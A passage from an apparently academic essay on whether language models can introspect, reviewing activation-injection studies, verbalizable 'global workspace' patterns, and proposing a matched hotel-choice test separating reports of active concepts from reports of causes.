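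The ratings were only weakly related to the activations before the question. Even where the relationship was clearly positive, those earlier activations explained only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while activations at the start of the answer explained 13.6 percent. The question typically shifted the activations by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted them just as much.

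It may seem fair to compare the rating only with the later measurement, since the rating is supposed to be about a current state. Pushing the models' activations in the happy direction usually raised the rating, so the models used that information to some extent. But a rating was most strongly related to the state it was meant to report in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A rating of interest might follow happiness or focus as closely as it followed interest, and it changed little when the researchers instead asked how interested the user seemed.

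These ratings are poor self-reports, but they aren't pure invention. They resemble the answer of someone who is asked how anxious she is and replies from a vague impression of how things are going. The measurements also have a weakness, because a pattern that separates happy from sad writing may track the tone of a text rather than any state of the model.

### Whether detecting a state is the same as representing it

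Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that correct detection doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some limit. The rule might detect injections very reliably, and the injections would cause its reports, but it wouldn't represent the activations as a state of the system. A model that classifies a film review as positive likewise uses its activations without reporting on them, and a model that detects injections may do the same.

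Singh and colleagues also tested whether models detect that their activations have been altered or only that something is unusual. Lindsey had compared injections with ordinary trials, where a model with either ability would have done equally well. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two cases apart. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, because people outside Anthropic have no access to the activations.

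Zou and colleagues reply that detecting something unusual can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's own output, and isn't just the changed state translated into words. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If an injection of "love" makes a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the report translates the state without any separate recognition of it. In their own task, by contrast, the answer is a position rather than the injected concept, and the gate heads can block that answer while the position is still available.

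The reply is enough to show that some of these reports aren't confabulated, since even the simple rule's output comes from the thing reported. Such reports would also be non-inferential, in the sense that they aren't based on an interpretation of behavior.

But the objection still counts against describing the models as having higher-order thoughts. An alarm that goes off whenever a system is in some state needn't represent the system as being in that state. Lindsey also requires an internal representation of the state as a state. He says he didn't show such a representation directly, and that the design of his questions gives only indirect evidence of one.

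In the trials with misleading prompts, when the prompt had made a concept prominent, a model that reported an injection may have been right that the concept was unusually prominent but wrong about the cause when it said someone had altered its activations. Pearson-Vogel's model made the same kind of mistake when it accepted a false description of what researchers had done to it.

### Kinds of state or availability for report

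These results match Nisbett and Wilson's distinction only roughly. Models sometimes detect what is present, and they have given false accounts of how they added numbers, wrote a poem or came to say "bread". But they usually fail to detect present contents, while their reports of trained preferences can be very accurate. This is nearly the opposite of what Carruthers claims about sensations and attitudes in people. It doesn't count against him, because the scores aren't on the same scale and an injected pattern isn't a sensation. But it suggests that the kind of state doesn't determine whether a model can report it.

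A better dividing line may be whether a state is available for the model to put into words. To find patterns that are available in this way, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated which pattern of activations makes a model more likely to say each word in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. Only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at any moment, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to an image that comes to mind, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture.

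These patterns are related to speech by design. To test whether they are special, the researchers split the full pattern for a concept into two parts, one made up of the verbalizable patterns and the other containing the remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. In one example, they asked Claude to think of a sport and replaced one part of the pattern for soccer with the corresponding part of another sport's pattern. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they replaced the verbalizable part, but in only 5 percent when they replaced the remainder.

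Information outside the verbalizable part can still guide behavior. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the verbalizable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently still had the information that the text was Spanish, in a form it could use for writing but not for reporting.

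In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, yet no numbers appeared among the verbalizable patterns. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing them changed the answer. A division by kinds of state can't explain why the same fact about the same text was available for report in one task but not in the other.

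Availability also fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that their model came to report its preferences accurately as the information moved to earlier layers, though the preferences themselves stayed the same. Gurnee and colleagues identified the verbalizable patterns from ordinary text, without asking the model about itself, so the patterns can predict which reports will be accurate. The explanation would be circular if "available" just meant that the model gives the right report.

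These verbalizable patterns may even explain some false self-reports. When the researchers made Claude begin its answer by claiming that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" had been active while the model read the question. So an answer that looked invented may have correctly named an active concept and been wrong only in saying that someone had injected it.

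This dividing line is close to Carruthers's own, which depends on what the brain broadcasts. But in Claude, something like an active intention seems to be available. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the final word, "fight", was among its verbalizable patterns before it began the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

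Carruthers could answer that "fight" is only a word and, like a sentence in inner speech, doesn't indicate whether the fight is planned, feared or remembered. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their method shows only which concepts are active, not how the model combines them. Claude may therefore have access to the content of a plan but not to the fact that it is a plan, in which case it would have to interpret itself to report an intention.

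The arithmetic results also blur the difference between contents and processes. As Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another. Each is both a step in a process and a content, and a model that could report all three would give a fairly good account of how it got the answer. It might still have nothing to report about how it added 4 and 17, which is the part the earlier Claude model described wrongly.

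However, availability doesn't guarantee that a report is accurate. When the researchers suppressed the most active verbalizable patterns, Claude described its stream of consciousness in a flat, mechanical way, with far fewer words for feelings and sensations. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years became flat in the same way. The patterns seem to support writing about experience in general, so vivid language in a model's self-description is weak evidence that the model has such experience.

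The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and it detects little in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the verbalizable patterns, so availability is a promising but still incomplete explanation of which reports succeed.

### A matched test

Most comparisons between reports of contents and reports of causes use different models, tasks and scores for each. A fairer test would make one known change in one model, then ask the model both what was present and what the change caused.

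Suppose a model has to choose between two hotels with similar descriptions. While it reads them, researchers inject one of ten concepts, such as bread or thunder, and stop injecting it before the model answers. They also run the model on the same text without the injection, and remove all randomness from its choice of words in both runs. If the model picks different hotels in the two runs, the injection changed its choice. This test would improve on the stocking study, where nobody could tell which shoppers had been swayed by position.

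The researchers then make two copies of the conversation. In the first, they ask which concept on a list, if any, was unusually active while the model read the descriptions. In the second, they ask which concept on the same list, if any, changed the model's choice. Using separate copies keeps one answer from influencing the other, and using the same list makes both answers equally hard to guess.

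| What happened | Correct answer about what was active | Correct answer about what changed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | None | None |
| Injection of "bread" that changed the choice | Bread | Bread |
| Injection of "bread" that left the choice the same | Bread | None |

The last row matters most. A model with access only to what was present may answer "bread" to both questions whenever it registers the injection, and it would be right about the cause only when the injection affected the choice. A model with some access to causes should name bread as the cause more often in the second row than in the third. Researchers would have to use equally strong injections in both rows, because a stronger one is both easier to detect and more likely to change the choice, which could produce the same difference without any access to causes.

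A test of these reports would also need some causes that are hard to guess. The model could guess from what it knows about weather that injecting "thunder" turned it against a hotel with a roof terrace, but it probably couldn't guess that injecting "bread" led it to favor one of two hotels that both serve breakfast. Another copy of the model could act as the observer, given the hotel descriptions, the choice and the injected concept but not the activations. The model's reports about causes would have to be more accurate than that observer's guesses.

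Correct answers to the first question wouldn't show that the model understands what the injected pattern does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar point about a method that translates activations into English. A description can contain enough information to pick out a state and still be wrong about its role in the network. The test therefore needs the second run, which establishes what the injection did without relying on anyone's description.

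The test could also compare the two ways of drawing the line. The researchers would inject only the verbalizable part of a concept in half of the trials and only the rest in the other half, at strengths that change the model's choice equally often. If the line falls between contents and causes, the model should do better on the first question in both halves. If the line depends on availability, the model should fail both questions when the verbalizable part is missing, and when that part is present, it should do well on the first question but on the second only if the connection between the concept and the choice is also available.
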